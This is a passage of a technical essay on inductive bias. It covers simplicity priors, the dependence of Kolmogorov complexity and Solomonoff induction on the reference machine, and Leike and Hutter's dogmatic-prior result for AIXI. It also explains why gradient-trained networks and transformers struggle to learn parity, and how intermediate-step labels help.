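Their evidence that networks share this bias comes from tasks the networks were not designed for. They turned rows of tables, including data on airline delays and clicks, into small images with one pixel per column, and gave them to networks built for photographs. The networks still predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels in these images are unrelated. In another test, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas.

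GPT-3 could have learned that tendency from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested smaller GPT-2-type models with random weights and no training. These too produced repetitive strings of bits far more often than irregular ones. Averaged over all 1,024 strings of ten bits, any method of guessing the next bit is right exactly half the time. The untrained models did better than chance on the simple strings, so they must have done worse than chance on others. This tradeoff improves prediction overall if most strings in the world are simple.

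A standard bound, which both Goldblum and colleagues and Wilson use, makes the terms of the exchange exact. Before seeing any data, give every function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent examples, every h satisfies

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

A function with a large weight that fits the data will probably do well on new examples from the same source. If every yes-or-no function of N inputs has equal weight, ln(1/P(h)) is N ln 2, and the square root in the bound is at least 0.58 whenever n is no larger than N. The bound then allows more error than a coin toss would produce, as expected from the counting argument. The bound can be informative when the weights favour compressible functions. Wilson cites a 2022 result that limits the error of a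 network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR10, with 95% confidence.

The bound holds for any weights chosen in advance, including weights that favour the cubic over the line. It does not guarantee that a heavily weighted function will fit the data. That depends on the world, and here proponents of the reply concede the main point of the theorems. Goldblum and colleagues say that learning across many problems requires biases "aligned with this structure", and Wilson makes a prior preference for some solutions a condition of good generalisation. They have good evidence that such a match exists for many ordinary datasets. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this, but they object that a match observed in the past is itself only experience. They also ask what the low complexity is relative to, since the length of a program depends on the language.

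Even a bias that suits real problems in general may not determine the right function in a particular case. In the three-bit example, a bias toward simple functions would rule out most of the 16 candidates, but OR and parity are both simple, so it would not settle which of the two the builders intended.

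## If all universal machines are equivalent, does it matter which one a learner uses?

Universal machines can all compute the same functions, but a function with a short program on one machine may need a longer one on another. A bias towards short programs therefore depends on the reference machine, the universal computer or programming language used to measure program length. The choice eventually makes little difference to a learner that predicts a long stream of data. But it can determine what a learner predicts from a handful of examples, and it can permanently affect a learner that chooses actions.

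### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for a string x, depends on the machine U that runs the program:

K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A function on three-bit strings also has a complexity, because its eight outputs form a string, such as 01111111 for OR or 01101001 for parity.

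The invariance theorem limits how much the machine matters. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof uses an interpreter for V, a program i that makes U imitate V. If p is the shortest program for x on V, U can run i followed by p and output x. So K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of i. Swapping the machines gives the same inequality in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on x, so the same c works for every string. Ray Solomonoff, who published this argument in 1964, called the interpreter "translation instructions", as Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen recount in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025).

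Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached the same idea independently in 1965, doubted that anyone could choose the reference machine in a non-arbitrary way. He guessed that complexity estimates from reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That difference is negligible for his own example, *War and Peace*, which takes up millions of bits, but it is large for a function on three-bit strings. A program can contain the function's eight outputs and print them, so no such function needs more than eight bits plus the printing instruction. A bound of hundreds of bits therefore allows any ordering of the 256 functions from simplest to most complex.

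Sterkenburg (2026) adds in *Solomonoff induction* that the order of choices matters. If we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer strings, the difference per bit shrinks towards zero. But if we fix the string first, we can pick machines that make the difference as large as we like.

### OR and parity in two languages

Circuits of logic gates show the effect on a small scale. Suppose first that the only available gates are AND, OR and NOT. Three-bit OR takes two gates, one to combine x with y and one to add z. Three-bit parity needs two XORs, each of which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Without an XOR gate, the builder has to write x XOR y as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), which uses four gates, so parity takes eight.

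Now suppose the available gates are XOR and AND. Three-bit parity takes two gates. x OR y becomes (x XOR y) XOR (x AND y), which takes three gates, and three-bit OR uses this construction twice, for a total of six.

| Available gates | Gates for OR | Gates for parity | Simpler function |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 2 | 8 | OR |
| XOR, AND | 6 | 2 | parity |

A learner could give each function a prior weight of 2^(−n), where n is the number of gates in its circuit. Both functions fit the four labels from the earlier example, so those labels don't change their relative weights. In the first language, OR has a weight of 1/4 and parity 1/256, so the learner treats OR as 64 times as likely as parity and predicts 1 for the string 011. In the second language, parity has a weight of 1/4 and OR 1/64, so the learner treats parity as 16 times as likely as OR and predicts 0.

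Changing the language shifted the odds by a factor of 16 × 64 = 1,024, or 2^10, because OR's description grew by four gates and parity's shrank by six. In general, a constant of c bits can change one weight by a factor of up to 2^c, and the odds between two functions by up to 4^c if one description grows by c bits and the other shrinks by c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same limit for the change in a single weight after all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If c is 100, which is modest by Kolmogorov's estimate, 4^c is about 10^60.

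Circuits exaggerate how much the choice of basic operations matters for long inputs. The parity of 1,000 bits takes 999 gates with XOR and 3,996 without it, because each XOR has to be built from four other gates. In a programming language, XOR can be defined once and reused, so leaving it out of the language lengthens the program only by that definition. This is why, in the invariance theorem, switching languages adds at most a constant to the length of the shortest program instead of multiplying that length by a constant.

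### For prediction, the machine's influence fades

Solomonoff's method, now called Solomonoff induction, uses every program at once. If coin flips supply the program for a universal machine, any particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so a short program is far more likely than a long one. Let M(x) be the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x. Given x, the method assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1. Programs whose output contradicts the data no longer count, and the rest keep their relative probabilities.

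No computer can carry out this method exactly, because no algorithm can determine which programs will produce more output and which will run forever without producing any more. Researchers use the method as an ideal of what a learner could do with unlimited computation.

Solomonoff induction's main guarantee limits how much worse it can predict than a rival. Suppose the rival's program has ℓ bits on the reference machine. The mixture M includes the rival with a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), so M gives any data at least about 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that the rival gives them. If a predictor's loss is measured in bits, as −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, Solomonoff induction's total loss can exceed the rival's by at most about ℓ bits, however long the data run on. If the rival's program has 20 bits on one machine and 320 on another, choosing the second machine weakens the guarantee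 by 300 bits, or 0.0003 bits per prediction over a million predictions.

A similar guarantee limits the number of wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite a proof that, on any sequence a deterministic program can generate, this number is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. When a computable random process generates the data, predictors based on different machines also converge with probability 1, although Sterkenburg notes that for any two of them there are some sequences on which they never agree.

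These results explain why specialists often treat the choice of machine as unimportant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the field's theorems always hold for every universal machine. But a prediction about the next bit generally depends on the machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, imagines a learner that has seen ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones. In a "gruesome" language, named after Goodman's "grue", the second program is shorter, so the learner expects a 1. More data will correct this learner, but another gruesome language would mislead it after a thousand zeros, and another after a million.

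On three-bit strings there is no long run in which to recover, since only four predictions remain after the four labels.

### For action, it may never fade

AIXI is an ideal agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 by adding actions to Solomonoff induction. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI weights every computable environment by a universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less. Like Solomonoff induction, it needs unlimited computation.

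Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. They construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow any computable policy, meaning any computable rule for choosing actions, for as long as that policy pays tolerably well. The construction goes as follows:

1. Choose a computable policy π, a small number ε and an ordinary universal prior ξ.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent does what π would do. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
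3. Form the new prior ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every computable environment had some weight in ξ and still has some in ξ′, so ξ′ is a legitimate universal prior.
4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes. No observation can therefore shift their relative weights, which stay at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ.
5. Compare the agent's options, with future reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Staying with π is worth whatever ξ expects π to earn. Leaving π earns nothing if ν is the true environment and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε.

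AIXI therefore stays with π whenever the expected reward from π is more than ε. If ε is 0.1, the weight on ν is about 91%, and the expected reward from leaving π is at most 0.091.

One of Leike and Hutter's examples is a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. It earns an average of 1/3, which is comfortably above ε, so a dogmatic AIXI keeps following it and does worse than an agent that guesses at random. (An AIXI that cares only about the very next reward escapes, because hell lies beyond its horizon.)

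The machine's influence on prediction fades because the data arrive whatever the learner predicts, so a bad hypothesis soon loses weight. The hypothesis about hell concerns only actions that the agent never takes, so no amount of experience with π can count against it. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it never finds out what rewards the alternatives would have brought.

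The dogmatic machine is also not very far from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that it needs −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to run an ordinary machine's programs, which is four bits when ε is 0.1. An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on an ordinary machine has to include a description of π and ε, which takes many bits for an elaborate policy but few for a simple one, such as always doing nothing. Requiring short interpreters in both directions would therefore exclude some dogmas, but not the simple ones.

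The same construction affects a well-known measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum when the prior is defined by certain machines, and that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another.

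A more exploratory agent can overcome a bad prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) adds deliberate exploration to AIXI, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine supplies the prior. But it must sometimes try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Some of those expectations are correct, and the agent cannot test them safely. It may also enter a trap, where the best remaining policy is easy to find but earns almost no reward.

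### Is any machine natural?

Gruesome and dogmatic machines look contrived, and a definition of a "natural" machine might exclude them. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to derive such a definition from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. He studied a random process in which universal computers repeatedly emulate one another, with shorter interpreters more likely to be chosen. The natural computers would be those with the highest probability in the process's stable distribution, but Müller proved that no such distribution exists on the set of all computers. He also suggests that the reason for this failure would make every other attempt fail, though restricting the set of computers may remove some of the dependence on the choice of machine.

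Hutter has proposed accepting only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine, but Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue instead that nobody faces a new problem knowing nothing, so the ideal learner can first take in everything already known, as one long history. That history should override most of the machine's influence before the new problem arrives. This is a reasonable answer to the gruesome machine that leads the learner to predict a change after ten zeros, but not to one that leads it to predict a change tomorrow.

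In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Young describes an ideal learner that uses past data to choose among the machines themselves. It starts with a "hyperprior", a set of weights on all universal machines. After each example, it multiplies every machine's weight by the probability that the machine assigned to that example.

The two gate languages are a small example of this. Suppose both have equal weight, and OR and parity are the only functions considered. The probability that the next problem is parity is 1/65 in the first language and 16/17 in the second, which averages to 48%. If the next problem is parity, the weight of the second language rises from 50% to 98%, and the probability that the following problem is also parity is 93%.

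Young proves that the learner's total excess loss on a dataset, compared with the process that generated it, is at most −log₂ of that process's weight in the hyperprior. The average excess per example therefore shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. But Young also proves that the priors obtained by averaging over machines are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors, so each average is a prior that some single universal machine would give. Averaging therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of hyperprior, much as the counting argument about past problems would suggest.

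### The trouble with approximations

All these learners need unlimited computation, which Neth argues creates a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff induction. They answer the objection that the choice of prior is arbitrary by saying that all universal priors converge, and the objection that the method is useless by saying that computers can approximate it. But computable approximations need not converge, so the defenders can't rely on both answers together.

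The argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1963). Take any computable predictor, and build a sequence by choosing at each step the bit to which it gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never does better than chance on it. Every computable predictor therefore fails to learn some computable sequence, and different predictors can fail on different ones. For example, one predictor may always give each bit a probability of ½ while another predicts only zeros from the start, and their predictions will never converge, however many zeros appear. Neth considers requiring all acceptable approximations to agree in the long run, but then there would be a computable sequence that all of them fail to learn, and the ideal was supposed to learn every such sequence.

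Sterkenburg goes further and argues that the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction has almost no content, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and time limit. Someone who prefers a particular approximation must therefore justify a particular inductive bias. Sterkenburg recommends studying the bias a learning method actually has and asking which data it suits. This seems right for practical purposes, since every system anyone can build is computable.

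### Simplicity from where one stands

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no machine is simplest in an absolute sense. They point out that any prior can count as a simplicity bias, because some code gives the shortest descriptions to whatever that prior makes most probable. They propose measuring how accessible a piece of information is from an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has.

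They illustrate this with the text of *Hamlet*, whose shortest description depends on what the reader already has. A reader with nothing else to go on needs the whole play written out. One with decompression software needs only a compressed file, one with an internet connection needs only a one-line download command, and one who knows the play by heart needs only its title.

In the formal version, a universal machine can read a second tape that contains all available background information, such as a snapshot of the internet. Solomonoff induction then favours programs that are short given that tape. If the tape includes a Python interpreter, the machine can run any Python program from a description only as long as the program itself plus a pointer to the interpreter. Someone must still choose a machine to read the tape, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people agree on one with short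 interpreters for common purposes. This choice matters less than it would without the tape, because anyone who prefers another language can find it there.

Their main theorem concerns how much better any rival could do. Up to a small constant,

The loss of Solomonoff induction with the tape exceeds the rival's loss by at most the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's code but not on the tape.

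The last quantity is the number of bits by which access to the rival's code would reduce the ideal learner's loss. This number can be small even when the code is long. For example, endless random digits make a rival's code infinitely long, but they carry no information about the data and so give the rival no advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably create information about the data, even with access to random numbers. A rival can therefore beat the ideal learner by much only if its code contains such information from the start.

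This gives them a reason to prefer the line f(x) = x to the cubic that fits the same three points. A short program can arrive at the line from f(4) = 4 alone. To arrive at the cubic from that one example, a program would have to contain information equivalent to the other two.

Putting background knowledge on the tape differs from including it in a single long history, as Rathmanner and Hutter do. Suppose the background knowledge is a very long string of zeros. A learner that treats the zeros as the start of the sequence it is predicting becomes almost certain that the next bit is 0. A learner that has them on the tape and starts afresh must keep some probability on 1, because the theorem requires it to compete with rivals that are scored only on the new data.

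The guarantee applies to the loss in bits described above, but it fails if the learner must commit to 0 or 1 and is scored by the number of mistakes. It also compares predictors with one another, and Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure the ideal learner will predict accurately. The approach gives a good reason to reject functions that nobody could have singled out in advance, but it is less useful for choosing between two functions that are both easy to specify. A tape that contains both gate languages has short programs for OR and for parity, and the preference between them depends on a few bits. Ebtekar and colleagues note that engineers determine an AI system's vantage point when they build the system. An engineer who wants parity could put the label for 011 on the tape, which would rule out OR in any language.

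## Which functions can training actually find?

An ideal learner can try every program, but gradient descent only moves a network's weights in small steps. It can fail to learn the parity function even when the training data contain every string with its correct label. It usually finds a function if getting part of it right lowers the error, but tends to get stuck if the error stays the same until nearly everything is right.

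### Why partial knowledge of parity earns nothing

Suppose the target is the majority of three bits, and a network has so far learned only to copy the first bit. It gets six of the eight possible inputs right, which is better than chance and gives training a partial solution to improve. If the target is parity, copying the first bit gets four inputs right, the same as guessing. Even a network that computes the parity of the first two bits gets only four right, because the third bit reverses the answer on the other four.

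In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah turned this observation into a theorem about a harder version of the problem, in which the label is the parity of a hidden subset of the d bits and the learner has to find out which bits belong to it. If 011 has the label 1, then exactly one of the second and third bits is in the subset. Each example gives an equation of this kind, and slightly more than d random examples are usually enough to solve for the subset by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations.

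Gradient descent uses the examples differently. With labels of +1 and −1 and squared error as the loss, the target affects the gradient only through an average over all inputs: the label times the rate at which the network's output changes with each weight. This average measures how well the target correlates with a fixed pattern. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so the 2^d possible targets are completely uncorrelated with one another, and no single pattern can correlate well with many of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that

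variance of the gradient across the possible targets ≤ G²/2^d,

where G limits how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. When d is 30, 2^d is about a billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than G/33,000. In ordinary training, which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, random error would drown out a signal that small.

The bound applies to every architecture, so a bigger network does not help. In an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the networks had 10d hidden units, enough to express the parity of any subset of d input bits. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. The difficulty comes from not knowing which subset to use. The researchers point out that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

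### Sensitive functions and narrow minima

Transformers have trouble even with the parity of all the bits, where there is no subset to find. In earlier experiments, recurrent networks learned this function easily and applied it correctly to longer strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the transformer's difficulty to the function's average sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of single-bit flips that would change the output, and its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of length n.

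For OR on three bits, flipping any bit of 000 changes the output, so 000 has a sensitivity of 3. The strings 001, 010 and 100 each have a sensitivity of 1, because only flipping the 1 changes the output. The other four strings have a sensitivity of 0, because no single flip changes the output. The average sensitivity over all eight strings is therefore 6/8, or 0.75.

| Function | Average sensitivity on 3 bits | Average sensitivity on n bits |
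|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.75 | n/2^(n−1) |
| First bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1.5 | about 0.8√n for large n |
| Parity | 3 | n |

At 100 bits, the figure is about 8 for majority and 100 for parity.

Because attention dilutes the effect of any one token, high sensitivity is difficult to achieve. With parity, every flipped bit has to reverse the answer. A transformer can magnify small differences through layer normalisation, an operation that divides a list of numbers by its spread. If the spread is tiny, the division magnifies a great deal. Hahn and Rofin prove that

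C × (average squared magnification) ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(n log n) − H/n,

where C grows with the size of the weights and H is the number of attention operations running side by side in a layer. For parity the right-hand side grows roughly as the square root of n, so longer strings need larger weights or stronger magnification. For majority it does not grow.

Strong magnification also magnifies small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin consider a tiny random change to the weights of a transformer that outputs +1 or −1. On very long strings, the average squared change in the output is at least the average sensitivity divided by the string length n, minus a term that is negligible for wide networks. For parity this bound comes to 1, the same change as if every output fell to 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority it shrinks towards zero. The weights that compute parity therefore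 lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss, and weights just outside it do badly on long strings. This would also explain why transformers that fit parity on short strings fail on longer ones, since any slight deviation from the exact solution affects the output once the strings are long enough.

Hahn and Rofin's experiments agree with their theory. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the output. For parity, the effect rose steadily with length. For majority and the first bit, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the effect rose sharply when the loss dropped to zero. But they discarded failed runs, so these measurements describe the solutions that training found, not how often it found them. The theorem covers encoders, where each token can attend to both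 earlier and later tokens. It also describes the shape of the loss, not the path that gradient descent takes across it.

A result from June 2026 concerns transformers before any training. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, choose all the weights at random from a bounded region. They prove that, with probability 1, the resulting transformer has at least

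N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with a sensitivity of zero once the length N is large enough, where D is the width of the network and L the number of layers. Parity has no such strings, since every flip changes the answer. The weights that compute parity at every length therefore take up zero volume, and a random starting point will almost surely miss them.

The proof assumes an encoder with softmax attention and answers that clear a fixed margin of confidence. It also sets to zero a small constant that layer normalisation normally includes to prevent division by zero. If the constant is positive, as it is in practice, the conclusion is stronger, because each transformer of this kind then gives the same answer to every long enough string.

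Results this broad are hard to apply to inputs of ordinary length. The theorem also rules out the function that returns the first bit, which Kövér and colleagues trained transformers to compute reliably at moderate lengths. For a network with four layers and a width of 256, until N passes about 200, the formula requires more zero-sensitivity strings than there are strings in total. Gradient descent can also find a function with zero volume, because it does not choose weights at random. In the three-bit network, a = 1 is a single point on a line, and training approached it without difficulty. The theorem supports the idea of a general bias against sensitive functions, but it cannot explain a failure on eight bits.

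### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson reported such a failure in October 2026 in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They worked out whether each of seven theories of what transformers can do makes a task easy or hard, then compared the answers with experiments. The 19 tasks include OR, majority, parity, list lookup, binary addition, bracket matching and finding paths through a network of points. Six of the theories are about what transformers can express, and only sensitivity is about what they can learn.

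The first experiment tested learning at a fixed input size. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and a width of 256 on inputs of size 8 to 256, with 256 to 65,536 examples and five runs per combination. They graded a task as easy if at least one run at size 256 reached 90% accuracy, after a correction for guessing. The second experiment tested length generalisation: networks trained on sizes 8 to 32 had to work at every tested size up to 256. The researchers searched across three network sizes and nine ways of encoding token position. The third experiment tested five existing language models, including GPT-5, which received a description of each task and three solved examples and had to answer without chain of thought.

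The table gives the number of correct predictions in each experiment, out of those that the theory made.

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Parity | Fixed size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention picks one earlier token | hard | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | Fixed-depth circuits without majority gates | hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
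| TC0 | Fixed-depth circuits with majority gates | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier tokens | hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Many machines exchange messages in a few rounds | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier text to later text | easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Hard if average sensitivity grows in proportion to length | hard | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

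Predictions of "hard" were correct more often than predictions of "easy". In the first experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. A task usually counts as easy because somebody has designed a suitable network by hand, or because a loose upper limit does not exclude it. Neither guarantees that training will find the weights. However, most of the tasks turned out to be hard, so calling every task hard would have scored 11 of 19 in the first experiment, ahead of TC0 and MPC, and 15 of 17 on the language models, ahead of every theory.

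Training found OR, as all seven theories predicted, and networks trained on strings of at most 32 bits still computed it on strings of 256. Training also found majority, and those networks worked at 256 bits too. Three of the theories wrongly class majority as hard because their version of attention cannot add up evidence from the whole string.

The networks failed to learn parity at the smallest size, eight bits. With 65,536 training examples, their accuracy on those examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs. There are 256 strings of eight bits, so each appeared about 256 times, and memorising 256 answers would have given a perfect score. Too little data cannot be the cause, and neither can overfitting, since the networks did not fit the training data. Altabaa and colleagues infer that the main obstacle is optimisation, meaning that gradient descent does not reach suitable weights.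 They suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the right explanation, and that the other theories that classify parity as hard do so for the wrong reason.

The inference is convincing for this way of training, in which each run lasted 2,048 steps. But Hahn and Rofin obtained transformers that computed the parity of 25 bits by using a different network and training schedule. Training can therefore find parity at these lengths, although it is difficult.

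Some functions with low sensitivity were also hard to find. The parity of two or three hidden bits is easy according to all seven theories. Training did find it at every size, but at 64 bits and above, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each size. This looks like the hidden-subset problem again, because the number of possible pairs of bits rises from 28 in a string of eight to 32,640 in a string of 256. Chained lookups were harder still. The networks learned to find the last place where the current symbol occurred and report the symbol after it. They learned to do this twice in a row only at size 8, and did not learn to do it three times in a row at any size. All three versions are easy according to five of the six theories that apply to this task.

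The language models solved only two of the 17 tasks they received at the largest size. They failed on majority and simple lookup, both of which the small networks had learned. But when GPT-5 could write intermediate text before answering, it solved most of the tasks on inputs of up to 128 items.

### Labels for the steps

Training can also supply intermediate results. One of the 19 tasks gives the network a list of connections between points and asks whether a particular connection is on the list. The small transformers could not learn this from the final answer alone. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labelled every entry according to whether it matched. After these changes, the networks learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. One configuration also worked on lists eight times as long as any in its training data. So the networks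 could express the function all along. Since the new version changed the order of the input as well as the labels, the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

For parity, the natural intermediate results are the parities of the first bit, the first two bits, the first three and so on. For the string 1011, they are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so a network's training error falls as soon as it learns this rule. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit however long the string is. When they trained transformers to write out these results, the minima stayed broad even at around 300 bits.

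Training data that include intermediate results can also make the parity of a hidden subset of bits easier to learn. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves this for d/2 hidden bits out of d. The number of gradient updates needed grows no faster than a fixed power of d when the data include the intermediate results, but when they include only the final label, the network's error stays close to 50% unless the number of updates grows exponentially with d.

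Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found a similar contrast with images. Each example was a set of small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. A network trained on the label alone for 20,000 steps made no progress once the sets were large enough. A network that also received the slope of each line learned much faster, in runs of only 2,500 steps.

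How the network is trained on the steps also matters. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) tests one-layer transformers on the parity of 8, 16 or 32 hidden bits out of 64. In one version, the network generated its own chain of steps, and training compared the whole chain with the correct one. The error fell considerably, but the network never fully solved the problem and eventually became unstable, because mistakes in early steps caused errors in later ones. The network solved the problem efficiently with "teacher forcing", in which it receives the correct earlier steps while it learns the next one. A self-consistency method that made the network learn one level of steps before the next also worked.

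*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) studies an extreme case, a very simple model that predicts each token with a linear formula applied to the text so far. Such a model cannot compute the XOR of two bits a and b in one step, but it can by writing three tokens: the first is 1 if a + b is at least 1, the second is 1 if a + b is at least 2, and the third, which is the XOR, is 1 if the first exceeds the second. This works because choosing a definite token at each step is a nonlinear operation. The paper proves that linear predictors of this kind can compute anything a Turing machine can, and that gradient descent can learn them efficiently when the training data includes the intermediate steps. The predictors need intermediate tokens to do this, and the paper calls the number needed "length complexity". For parity, a longer chain can reduce the number of examples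 or the computation needed to learn.

This form of universality is about learning, unlike the theorems about what networks can express. But someone has to write out the steps, which usually requires already knowing a program for the task. The steps also have to appear on inputs that distinguish the intended program from the alternatives. In the earlier examples 000, 001, 010 and 100, the natural intermediate results for OR show whether a 1 has appeared so far. On 010 they are 0, 1 and 1, and so are the running parities. The two lists are identical on all four strings, so labelling every step would make both functions easier to find without favouring either.

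### Can gradient descent learn everything that is learnable?

Most proofs that gradient descent finds a function cover a narrow class of functions. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study functions that average the inputs at certain fixed positions and apply a simple formula to the result. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer recovers both the positions and the formula, with excess error that falls in proportion to 1/T after T training steps. The proof assumes unlimited data from a normal distribution and attention that depends only on position.

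Finding the best weights can be a very hard computational problem. In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) study a one-layer transformer without softmax that predicts random sequences in which each bit depends on the one before. They give a formula for the best solution in an enlarged set of parameters, but prove that recovering actual weights that match it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

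Surprisingly, gradient descent can, in one sense, learn anything that any efficient method can. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) take any learning algorithm whose running time and number of examples grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and construct a network of manageable size with specially chosen starting weights. Ordinary gradient descent from those weights, using one example per step, then learns almost as accurately as the original algorithm.

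The starting weights make the network emulate the algorithm. Some weights serve as memory, and the rest of the network makes each gradient step change this memory as the algorithm would. If the algorithm is Gaussian elimination, the network learns hidden parities with accuracy that approaches 100% as the strings get longer. The starting weights do not depend on which parity is the target, so the network learns it from the examples.

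Using one example at a time is essential because each example gives an equation about the hidden subset, and averaging over all examples removes almost all of that information. Abbe and Sandon prove that if every step uses the average over all inputs, with a tiny amount of random noise, then for large n a network of manageable size cannot learn hidden parities in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever its starting weights. This holds even if the variance of the noise is as small as 2^(−n/10). If the subset contains k bits, this kind of gradient descent can learn the parity only when k stays fixed as n grows.

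The positive result does not contradict the transformer experiments, because those started from random weights. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use their construction, since anyone who has a good learning algorithm can run it directly. Their theorem shows that a proof that training fails must assume something more about the starting weights, the batches or the noise.

The theorem also does not determine which function a network will learn. Suppose two builders use the construction on the four three-bit examples. One builds a network that emulates an algorithm that looks for the smallest circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The other builds a network that emulates an algorithm that looks for the smallest circuit of XOR and AND gates. Both networks train by gradient descent on the same labels, but the first learns OR and the second learns parity. The theorem holds for both because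 it guarantees only that each network will do as well as the algorithm it emulates.

Abbe and Sandon also describe a more general starting point, which emulates a single algorithm able to learn everything learnable within given limits on time and examples. Even that algorithm needs an inductive bias to choose an answer for 011.

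## Among the functions that fit, which does training prefer?

When many functions fit the examples, training usually settles on one that is simple relative to the network's architecture. One reason is that simple functions generally correspond to a larger share of the possible weight settings than complex ones, so a search is more likely to find them. Another is that gradient descent reaches some solutions more readily than others that fit equally well. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes.

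### The share of weights behind each function

The three-bit network from the first section is small enough to work out exactly. Its output is a·s + b·max(s − 1, 0) + c·max(s − 2, 0), where s is the number of 1s in the string. Suppose an output above 0.5 counts as a 1, and a, b and c are each drawn at random from between −3 and 3. The network fits the four labels whenever a is above 0.5, which happens in 42% of draws. The weights that fit produce four different functions.

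| Answer for two 1s | Answer for three 1s | Function | Share of the fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | OR | 82.6% |
| 0 | 0 | exactly one 1 | 8.6% |
| 1 | 0 | one or two 1s | 7.0% |
| 0 | 1 | parity | 1.8% |

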